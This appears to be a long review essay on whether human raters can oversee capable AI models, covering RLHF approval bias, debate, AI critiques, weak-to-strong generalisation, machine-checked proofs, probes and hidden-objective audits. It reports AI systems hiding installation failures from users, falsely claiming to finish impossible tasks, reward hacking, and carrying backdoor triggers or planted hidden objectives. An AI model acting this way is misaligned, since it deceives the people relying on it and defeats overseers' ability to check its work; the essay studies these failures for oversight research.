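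These participants, however, were not raters. Nobody had asked them to look for errors, and policy proposals have no answer key, so changing their minds was not a mistake. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade by providing information. A paid reviewer with a medical reference book would presumably catch more errors. The automated checker probably misjudged some claims, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

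This weakness matters even when a model has not been instructed to persuade. If reviewers approve answers that contain more claims, training on their approval will favour such answers, whether or not the claims are true. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who were paid to judge correctness, also accepted many false answers. That experiment had a small sample and contested training, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had a large sample but no checking task. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that raters can rely on a feeling that something is wrong.

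Knowing more about the issue gave people limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is more reassuring about public opinion than about ratings, because raters record their verdicts within minutes and developers train on those verdicts.

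### Checking an answer and producing one

People can often check an answer they could not have produced, so raters may be able to judge work well beyond what they could do themselves. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. A reviewer who would never have suspected an interaction between two drugs can look it up once it appears in the model's answer.

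Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) extends this optimism to alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Much of that research resembles ordinary experimental science, which Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating. But he suspects that some kinds are harder to evaluate than work in other fields.

How much easier it is to check a claim than to produce it depends on the claim. One severe reaction can show that a drug combination is not safe for everyone, but no number of healthy patients can show that it is. A reviewer can look up whether two drugs interact, but to confirm that nothing else on the patient's list matters, she has to know what could matter. Omissions are hard to check for the same reason.

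The model might help by pointing out flaws in its own answers. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike reported a surprisingly small gap between the flaws that language models could detect in their answers and the flaws they described when asked. He asked why models' hidden knowledge was so hard to demonstrate if it was a large problem. Those models were far weaker than current ones, and the result doesn't cover flaws that a model cannot detect. It also depends on someone asking. GPT-5.5's false claims to have finished an impossible task show that a model may not volunteer the problem.

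### More time and better tools

Raters' competence can be improved. Bowkis and colleagues list several ways to do this: select and train the judges, design displays that highlight the important decisions, and have the judges deliberate in a structured way or argue against one another. They expect these methods to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited, but they do not measure how much the methods could improve it.

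Any group of raters, with any given tools, will find some tasks too hard, but this does not show that a particular model's tasks are among them. If the medical company stopped updating its model, specialists could spend a year investigating 100 of the model's recommendations and might learn to judge the rest. But if the company releases a more capable model every few months, the specialists may never catch up.

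Limiting the length and speed of the model's arguments reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in those experiments, so slowing a model down might make raters reject more of both. Their judgment improves only if rejections of bad answers increase more than rejections of good ones.

### Catching contradictions

Raters can sometimes catch an error without knowing the right answer, because two contradictory answers cannot both be correct. If the company asks the model 100 questions twice, in different words, and ten pairs of answers contradict each other, at least ten of the 200 answers must be wrong.

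This gives a minimum number of errors but no maximum, so all 200 answers could be wrong even if no pair conflicts. Finding no contradictions therefore doesn't certify that the model is reliable, though finding some can show that it isn't. Training on approval may also remove contradictions before it removes the underlying errors, since the reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to contradict itself less without becoming more accurate.

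### Pooling many raters

Averaging or voting removes errors that raters make independently. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of spotting a particular wrong dose. A majority of 101 reviewers will then spot it about 98% of the time. But if the answer is so convincing that each reviewer has only a 40% chance, a majority will spot it about 2% of the time, and adding reviewers will make the wrong verdict even more likely.

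Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed panels of automated judges that score answers. If J judges make errors of equal average size, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel is worth as much as this number of independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

When the correlation between judges, ρ, is 0.5, four judges count as 1.6 independent judges and 100 count as 1.98, and no panel reaches two. In a test with real reward models, four judges counted as about 1.5. If every further judge were correlated to the same degree, even an unlimited panel would count as about 1.8.

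Afrin and Shihab prove that, without outside information, a company cannot detect errors its raters share by tracking how much they disagree. Disagreement reveals only errors that differ between raters. If an answer is ten points worse than it seems and every rater overrates it by ten points, the scores are the same as if the answer were as good as it seems and the raters were right.

Selecting for high scores can also favor answers that benefit from errors the raters share. If a developer generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, the panel may overrate that answer. The upper bound that Afrin and Shihab derive for this overrating grows with √(log K) and with the correlation between raters' errors.

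Pooling judges' scores still helps. In one experiment, a small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and panels of reward models acted as judges to choose among them. On the 120 problems reserved for testing, five-judge panels chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, and they overrated the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly improved on the plain average. But averaging five judges' scores selected a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates.

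The judges in this test were reward models, and human raters' errors may be less correlated, especially if the raters have different training. A panel with a cardiologist, a pharmacist and a kidney specialist will probably share fewer mistakes than three cardiologists. The formula also applies to people's numerical scores, but to know how much a human panel helps, the company has to measure the correlation between its members' errors, which requires answers whose quality it already knows.

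### Where training leaves the errors

Premise 3 is about the kind of errors that remain after training, not how many there are. If training reduced the unsound recommendations from 100 in 1,000 to two, the model would be far safer even if the specialists missed both. But the specialists would also see no apparent mistakes if 60 of the 1,000 recommendations were unsound and they missed all 60.

The best direct measurement is still Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved a model's wrong outputs 18 to 24 percentage points more often after the model was trained. The dispute over their training code leaves the typical size of the effect unknown. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement,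 and Greenblatt is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers fixed the grading.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also gives a mathematical result for raters who understand everything they see but see only part of what the system did. For example, an AI agent that installs software or searches patient records does much of its work out of sight. The paper assumes that such a rater forms beliefs about the unseen part and prefers whatever looks better on average given those beliefs. RLHF then trains the system to do what looks best to the rater.

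One of their examples is an assistant that can hide error messages from a risky installation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a success scores 4 points, a visible failure −6, and a hidden failure −7. The log is empty both when the assistant skips the installation and when it hides a failure, so the user has to guess which happened. A trusting user thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, and a suspicious user thinks there is a 90% chance.

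| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to a trusting user | How it looks to a suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.4 | −6.3 |
| Tries it openly | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tries it and hides any failure | −1.5 | 1.3 | −1.15 |

The assistant should skip the installation, but it learns from the trusting user's ratings to hide failures instead. It learns from the suspicious user's ratings to attempt the installation openly, because that user considers an empty log worse than a likely, visible failure.

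Lang and colleagues call the trusting user's problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the system looks better because the rater overestimates it more. They call the suspicious user's problem *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value so that the rater does not underestimate it. They prove that if no behaviour is both truly the best and the best-looking, training that fully optimises for the rater's view produces at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. "Deceptive" here describes an effect on the rater and does not require the system to have an aim.

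This supports premise 3 in principle, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs or how serious it is, because real training does not optimise perfectly. Lang and colleagues also note that a rater who knew exactly how the system tends to behave, and reasoned perfectly about it, would give accurate feedback on average even without seeing anything. The damage therefore comes from misplaced trust or suspicion, which missing information makes possible.

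A developer who knows what raters can see and what they believe can correct for some of this. In four small simulations where ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour, the corrected method found the best behaviour in three. The researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to determine which behaviour was best. In that simulation, a user whose installation succeeds sees the same message whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so her ratings reveal only an average of how she values the two kinds of success.

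The simplest remedy is often to show raters more of what the system did, but this stops working when the record is too long for them to read.

### When AI systems do the safety research

Bowkis and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument. It concerns a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next generation of agents safe. Each generation helps produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next one is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment looks good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, and they start work on the generation after that. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the research, but worry that the agents will make mistakes that nobody notices.

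"Fuzzy" research tasks lack the clear standards of success that a task like proving a theorem has. Some are still easy to supervise, since anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define a bus exactly. The dangerous ones are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Producing a safety assessment involves at least two such tasks. Researchers have to judge how much indirect measures, such as honesty tests, reveal about a system's behaviour when it could do serious harm. They also have to combine many studies whose errors may be related. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least one in ten.

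Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to spot:

| Reason | Why reviewers may miss more errors | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers overlook | Argued; Wen and colleagues measured a similar effect on other tasks |
| Alien mistakes | Agents make mistakes that a human colleague would not, so reviewers do not look for them | Argued, with a hypothetical example |
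| Correlated research | Agents with the same weights and training data repeat one another's mistakes | Argued; Afrin and Shihab measured correlated errors in reward models |
| Volume of research | A larger body of work contains more hidden links, and reviewers have less time for each study | Argued, with reference to research on automation bias |
| Arguments people cannot follow | Future solutions may rely on concepts that humans do not have | Conjecture about future systems |

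Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in equivalent human research. The paper's figures on current models concern cheating on tests and false claims of success, and Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They suggest an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. If researchers also hid comparable errors in human work, they could directly compare how many errors reviewers miss in each.

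Scientists have often recovered from bad judgement. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. They argue that alignment researchers lack a safe way to learn from their errors, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a harmful system before anyone discovers the mistake.

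This claim is too strong for AI systems in general. OpenAI misjudged the GPT-4o update, but learned from releasing it that something was wrong and withdrew it within days. The claim is more convincing for a system that could do irreversible harm, or one that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do harm. Even then it has to rest on argument, because nobody can safely release such a system to measure what happens.

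A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly argues that developers can ultimately use objective measures such as revenue to check whether their systems are becoming more capable, and can try again after a failure. But they have to rely on possibly faulty human judgement to evaluate alignment.

### Replies to the safety-research version

Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, and one reader thinks they overestimate the danger of false confidence. In this reader's view, people will know that AI research contains errors, even if they can't tell where, and will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then shift people's views only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. This would slow progress but wouldn't necessarily lead to the release of a dangerous system.

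Careful reviewers may well do this, but they need to know how much to discount. Bowman and colleagues' participants became overconfident on exam questions even though they saw the correct answer after each one. Reviewers of safety research would rarely get such clear feedback.

Another reader, who works on testing AI systems that act in the physical world, thinks part of the supervision problem is easier than the paper implies. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and check whether the system behaved acceptably in each. The medical company could use this method to find that it had never tested the model on pregnant patients with kidney disease. The reader concedes that the method cannot prove the list complete, does not solve the problem of correlated evidence, and does not show whether a test measures anything relevant to alignment.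 The company would still need someone able to judge the recommendations in each situation.

A third reader thinks Bowkis and colleagues may have underestimated the difficulty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced mortgage-related investments using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Their calculations made sense given that data, and combining more of them would not have revealed the problem with relying on it. AI agents that inherit a mistaken idea of what safety means could likewise produce much competent research on the wrong question.

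Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes Anthropic's Claude models gradually taking over research tasks during 2025, such as writing code and searching for misbehaviour in other models. Leike expects the transition to automated research to be fairly continuous, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go. He says, however, that fuzzy tasks may become a bottleneck.

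Small steps reduce the harm from errors that show up quickly. If the medical company gives a new drug combination to 10 patients, then 100, then 1,000, it will probably discover a common side effect before many people suffer from it. But if the combination damages the kidneys over ten years, the company could complete all three stages within a year and find nothing wrong.

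## Evidence that does not rest on unaided human judgement

The medical company has nobody better informed than its specialists to judge the new drug combinations. It could still help them judge better, ask them narrower questions, or gather evidence that doesn't depend on their verdicts. Most of this evidence is about whether the recommendations are correct rather than what the model pursues.

### Debate between two models

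In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. For a new drug combination, one copy would argue that it is safe and the other that it is dangerous. The specialist judging the debate does not have to find the flaw in an argument herself, because the opposing debater gains by pointing it out. This works only if exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it.

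*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on hard questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds. A tool verified their quotations, as in Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who also had the quotation tool but had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

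Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% after a debate. Khan and colleagues expect people who have read the story to score at least 89%. Debate closed 97% of the gap between unaided judges and readers if readers would score 89%, and 70% of it if they would score 100%.

The researchers also tested the effect of making advisers and debaters more persuasive. They had models write several versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, because the selection helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Such selection is a form of optimisation, so the debate result is a partial exception to the premise that optimisation concentrates errors where raters miss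 them. However, the judges in this part of the study were language models, and nobody trained the debaters on the verdicts.

The judges' ignorance was also easy to remedy, because they had not read the story and a verified quotation could supply the part they needed. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. A quotation would not be enough for a specialist who lacks the concepts to understand a drug's mechanism.

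Earlier experiments had found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one human-written argument for each answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments by professional writers. Its 16 judges had five minutes per judgement and could look at the passage. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, and these differences were not statistically significant.

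These judges could search the passage themselves, and even those who saw no arguments saw extracts chosen by the writers, so the arguments had less to add than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. There, the arguments were the judges' only source of information about the story, so much of the rise from 60% to 88% may have come from the quotations. The ten-point lead over a single adviser is a better estimate of how much the opposition between debaters contributed.

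### Newer studies with human judges

A company's reviewers usually know which answer the model prefers, and they expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position. They told 192 participants that a chatbot was right most of the time but not always. Each participant answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had recorded the chatbot's answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four were right.

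Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its recorded answers. Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both options. This half scored 73% and the other half 69%, but the planned tests found no overall benefit. An exploratory analysis did find that the arguments helped when the chatbot was wrong.

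From the published counts, we can roughly estimate how well participants separated right answers from wrong ones. They finished with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the chatbot got wrong, so they failed to correct 62.5% of its errors. On the questions it got right, they were right about 82% of the time. If we count undecided participants as agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong, participants' agreement multiplies the odds that it was right by only about 1.3.

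In 40 of the 72 successful cases, participants questioned the chatbot skilfully, drawing out contradictions or piecing together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot happened to support the right answer.

In a second study, participants researched a model's long answers online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not the model gave them guidance on checking its claims.

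Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the first sandwiching experiment, in which people with a chatbot outscored both people alone and the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this does not show that questioning the assistant made answers worse. But it suggests that participants could have scored much higher by answering when they knew the answer and copying the assistant when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question its supervisors can.

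*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these human studies, with 507 participants. Participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim, with no shared text to quote from. Participants who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

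The improvement is statistically significant, but the participants may still have finished no better than chance. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points if the group had 92 people, which is consistent with the percentages. A group that starts below 50% would also improve if some of its members changed their minds at random. This explanation is less likely because another group started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading debates, although that rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

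Pooling the judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined them into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Confident verdicts were more reliable than others, but much less reliable than those in Khan and colleagues' experiment with verified quotations. After reading debates, judges were right in 75% of the judgements they made with at least 85% confidence, and only 27.6% of their judgements were that confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. Access to checkable evidence plausibly explains much of the gap, though the tasks and judges also differed.

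A developer would probably want language models to judge most debates, since people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates can make a model judge less accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

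Developers can also train models on the outcomes of debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge produces better training labels with debate than with a single adviser. Carro and colleagues cite two other recent studies. In one, training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, it improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

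Debate can make approval better evidence that an answer is correct. It does little to show what the model's objective is, because this training rewards a debater for winning the judge's approval. If the format works, a model that pursues approval will usually argue well for the truth.

### AI-written critiques

A company can get some of the benefit of debate with less work by having a model list the flaws in an answer and asking reviewers which of them are real. How much this helps depends on whether the model finds errors that the reviewers would have missed.

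Suppose reviewers approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. A critic finds a flaw in half of the incorrect answers and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones, and the reviewers reject everything it flags. If the critic's findings are unrelated to what the reviewers would have noticed, approval of incorrect answers falls from 40% to 20%, and approval of correct answers falls from 80% to 72%. But if the critic finds only flaws that the reviewers would have spotted anyway, they still approve 40% of incorrect answers, and they reject some correct answers they would otherwise have approved.

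The AI conference AAAI tried AI-written critiques on a large scale by commissioning AI reviews of papers submitted for 2026. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a survey of authors, reviewers and committee members drew 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

That is an approval rate for critiques, so it raises the same question as an approval rate for answers. Some respondents had written the papers themselves, so they knew the work well but may not have known about the mistakes in it. The organisers also ran a more informative test, in which they inserted errors into published papers. The review system caught significantly more of these errors than the underlying model did alone. A medical company could run a similar test with errors that its specialists have missed before.

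### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A patient's symptoms might point to the heart, lungs, kidneys or gut, and a cardiologist may only be able to rule out the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such answers, even if nobody identifies the right diagnosis.

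For each case, the company picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the problem belongs to their field. It sets aside the cases where the specialist says yes. In the others, the specialist has ruled out one of the three wrong diagnoses, each with equal probability. The specialist therefore never rules out the model's diagnosis when it is correct, and rules it out a third of the time when it is wrong.

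Suppose the specialists rule out a diagnosis in 300 cases, and the model had chosen that diagnosis in 30 of them. Since only a third of its errors should show up this way, it probably made about 90 errors, which puts its accuracy at 70%. In general, if there are K options and the model avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, the estimate of its accuracy A is

A = (K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 2.7 − 2 = 0.7. Yin and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average across repeated samples.

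The estimate is less precise than one based on known diagnoses. With 300 rejections, its margin of error is about ten percentage points, about twice the margin with 300 known diagnoses. To match the precision of n known diagnoses, the company needs (1 + (K − 2)/A)·n rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is almost four times as many here, and it would be 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

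The method also multiplies the specialists' mistakes. If they ruled out the true diagnosis in six more cases where the model had chosen it, the count would rise from 30 to 36 and the estimate would fall from 70% to 64%. The method further assumes that the true diagnosis is on the list and belongs to exactly one field.

The experiments support the arithmetic better than they support these assumptions. Yin and colleagues simulated the experts' rejections from answer keys, so the results do not include any mistakes that specialists might make. On a set of medical abstracts, the model's estimated accuracy was 68.8% from the simulated rejections and 70.4% from ordinary labels.

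The researchers also used the estimates to score AI agent designs in an automated search, and the resulting agents did better than several hand-built ones. Doing this with real specialists would bring back optimisation pressure. If the kidney specialist claimed too many cases, designs that over-diagnosed kidney disease would score well.

This method weakens the premise that raters cannot judge tasks beyond their competence, because a group can measure accuracy on questions that none of its members could answer alone. It helps less with the company's drug combinations, where the danger may come from an interaction between the heart drug and the kidney drug that neither specialist can rule out from their own field.

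### Whether a model can outgrow its supervisors

The argument about raters' competence assumed that success on tasks people can judge does not guarantee success on tasks they cannot. Researchers can study how often success carries over by using a weak model in place of the human supervisors. They train a stronger model on the weak model's labels, including its mistakes, and check the stronger model's answers against the correct ones.

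Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. Their measure, performance gap recovered, works like the gap recovered in a sandwiching experiment, with the weak model in place of the unaided non-experts and the strong model trained on true answers in place of the experts.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5 once they added a loss term that favoured its own confident answers over the labels. The approach worked much less well when they trained reward models on preferences, the case closest to RLHF.

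A student can beat its teacher in this way if it already represents the right answer and the labels only indicate which task to do. It can learn to copy the teacher's mistakes only if they follow a pattern. Using a weak model in place of people is therefore risky, because a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing and may predict human misconceptions more easily than another model's errors.

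A student that corrects its teacher's mistakes is evidently doing more than simulating that teacher. This is some evidence against the simplest form of approval-seeking, though the student might still be simulating someone better informed.

Researchers have started to hand such experiments over to AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which agents try to improve the performance gap recovered, a metric that people designed. They warn that if agents later design the metrics too, a flaw in one metric could affect all the research that relies on it.

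Their own example of carry-over is training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design new ones. If nobody can judge the new tests, nobody can measure the carry-over directly, so they suggest practising on research that people finished after the model's training data ended. Researchers then have the answers, but the training data does not include them.

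The medical company could do the same with drug trials. It would train the model on cases that its specialists can judge, then ask it to predict the results of trials published after its training data ended. Good predictions would support relying on the model for similar drugs and outcomes, but less so for the combinations the company is worried about, which are unlike any that doctors have tried.

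### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step against a fixed set of rules. Someone has to write the statement and the proof in a formal language, but the program then accepts or rejects the proof without relying on anyone's opinion. The result does not depend on how persuasive the author is or what the author was trying to achieve.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models, many of them with machine-checked proofs. A mathematician can know that the formal statements of those results are true without following the whole argument. The other results still need expert readers, who could miss an error in a long and fluent argument.

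People must still confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 2 − 3 equals 0. A mathematician who forgets this may misread a theorem as a claim about ordinary subtraction. A theorem can also be true but empty, because nothing can satisfy its conditions. The checker accepts a valid proof in both cases.

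The same problem arises when engineers prove things about software. Suppose the medical company proves that its program never recommends more than the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. If the formal statement counts only the paracetamol the program recommends, a patient who also takes a cold remedy containing the drug could still overdose.

Checking a statement is usually much easier than checking its proof. A mathematician might have to read ten lines and the definitions behind them instead of a 200-page proof. This leaves people with a smaller judgement to make, which they are more likely to get right if the definitions are familiar. New definitions need the same scrutiny as the statement.

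If a developer supplies the statements to be proved and rewards a model when a proof checker accepts its proofs, the model gains nothing by sounding convincing. If the model also writes the statements, training may favour statements that are easy to prove and only look like the intended result. The developer then needs people to compare each statement with the original question.

Few of the company's questions can be settled by proof alone. A proof can show that a drug combination will help patients only if someone first supplies assumptions about how their bodies work, and those assumptions need their own evidence. A valid proof also doesn't show whether the model's objective was to be correct or only to have the checker accept its answer.

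### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of an objective inside the network. A probe is a small detector that estimates from a model's internal activity whether some property is present, such as whether the model represents the program it is writing as flawed.

One probe seemed extremely successful at detecting flawed code. According to Wen and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. MacDiarmid's group built the probe by comparing the model's internal activity on two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is helpful and one in which it says it is not. The difference gave them a direction to look for in the model's activity on other texts. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair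 of flawed and sound outputs 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The detector that did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own RLHF model used a similar method. They had even replaced the simple comparison with a small trained network, tried different layers and training settings, and reported the best result.

The two models probably differ in what there is to detect. The first had learned two distinct ways of behaving and a trigger that switched between them. The RLHF model may not have represented the error in a particular program at all, leaving no internal sign to detect. There may also have been a sign that the probe missed. A probe that detects nothing is therefore not proof that a model is honest, and success in detecting a planted fault is weak evidence that a probe will detect faults that arise in ordinary training.

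A probe tests for something specific, but a company may not know what to test for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever reward models rate highly. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data. They studied its internal activity, searched the data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

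Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the company's original question, because the planted objective was a form of approval-seeking. It is encouraging that people could find such an objective at all. But a hospital that buys access to a model is usually in the fourth team's position, as are the company's reviewers.

The planted objective was probably easier to find than one that had emerged by accident, because Marks and colleagues had taught it partly through documents describing the flaws of reward models. If a model learned from ordinary ratings to seek approval, its training data would contain no such documents. Anthropic later searched the internal activity of Opus 4.8, a production model, for signs of a grader, but nobody knew that model's true objective, so nobody could check the findings against it.

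Three successes out of three also leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if the teams counted as independent trials, their results would be compatible with a success rate as low as 37%. They all investigated the same model, so the results are even weaker evidence of how often such teams would succeed with other models.

The value of a clean audit depends heavily on how often auditors detect hidden objectives that are there. Suppose they wrongly report one in 20% of models that have none. If they detect 90% of real ones, a clean report multiplies the odds that the model has no hidden objective by 0.8/0.1, or eight. If they detect only 37%, the factor is 0.8/0.63, or about 1.3. To learn which detection rate is more realistic, researchers would have to give auditors many models, some with planted objectives of different kinds and some with none, without telling them which were which.
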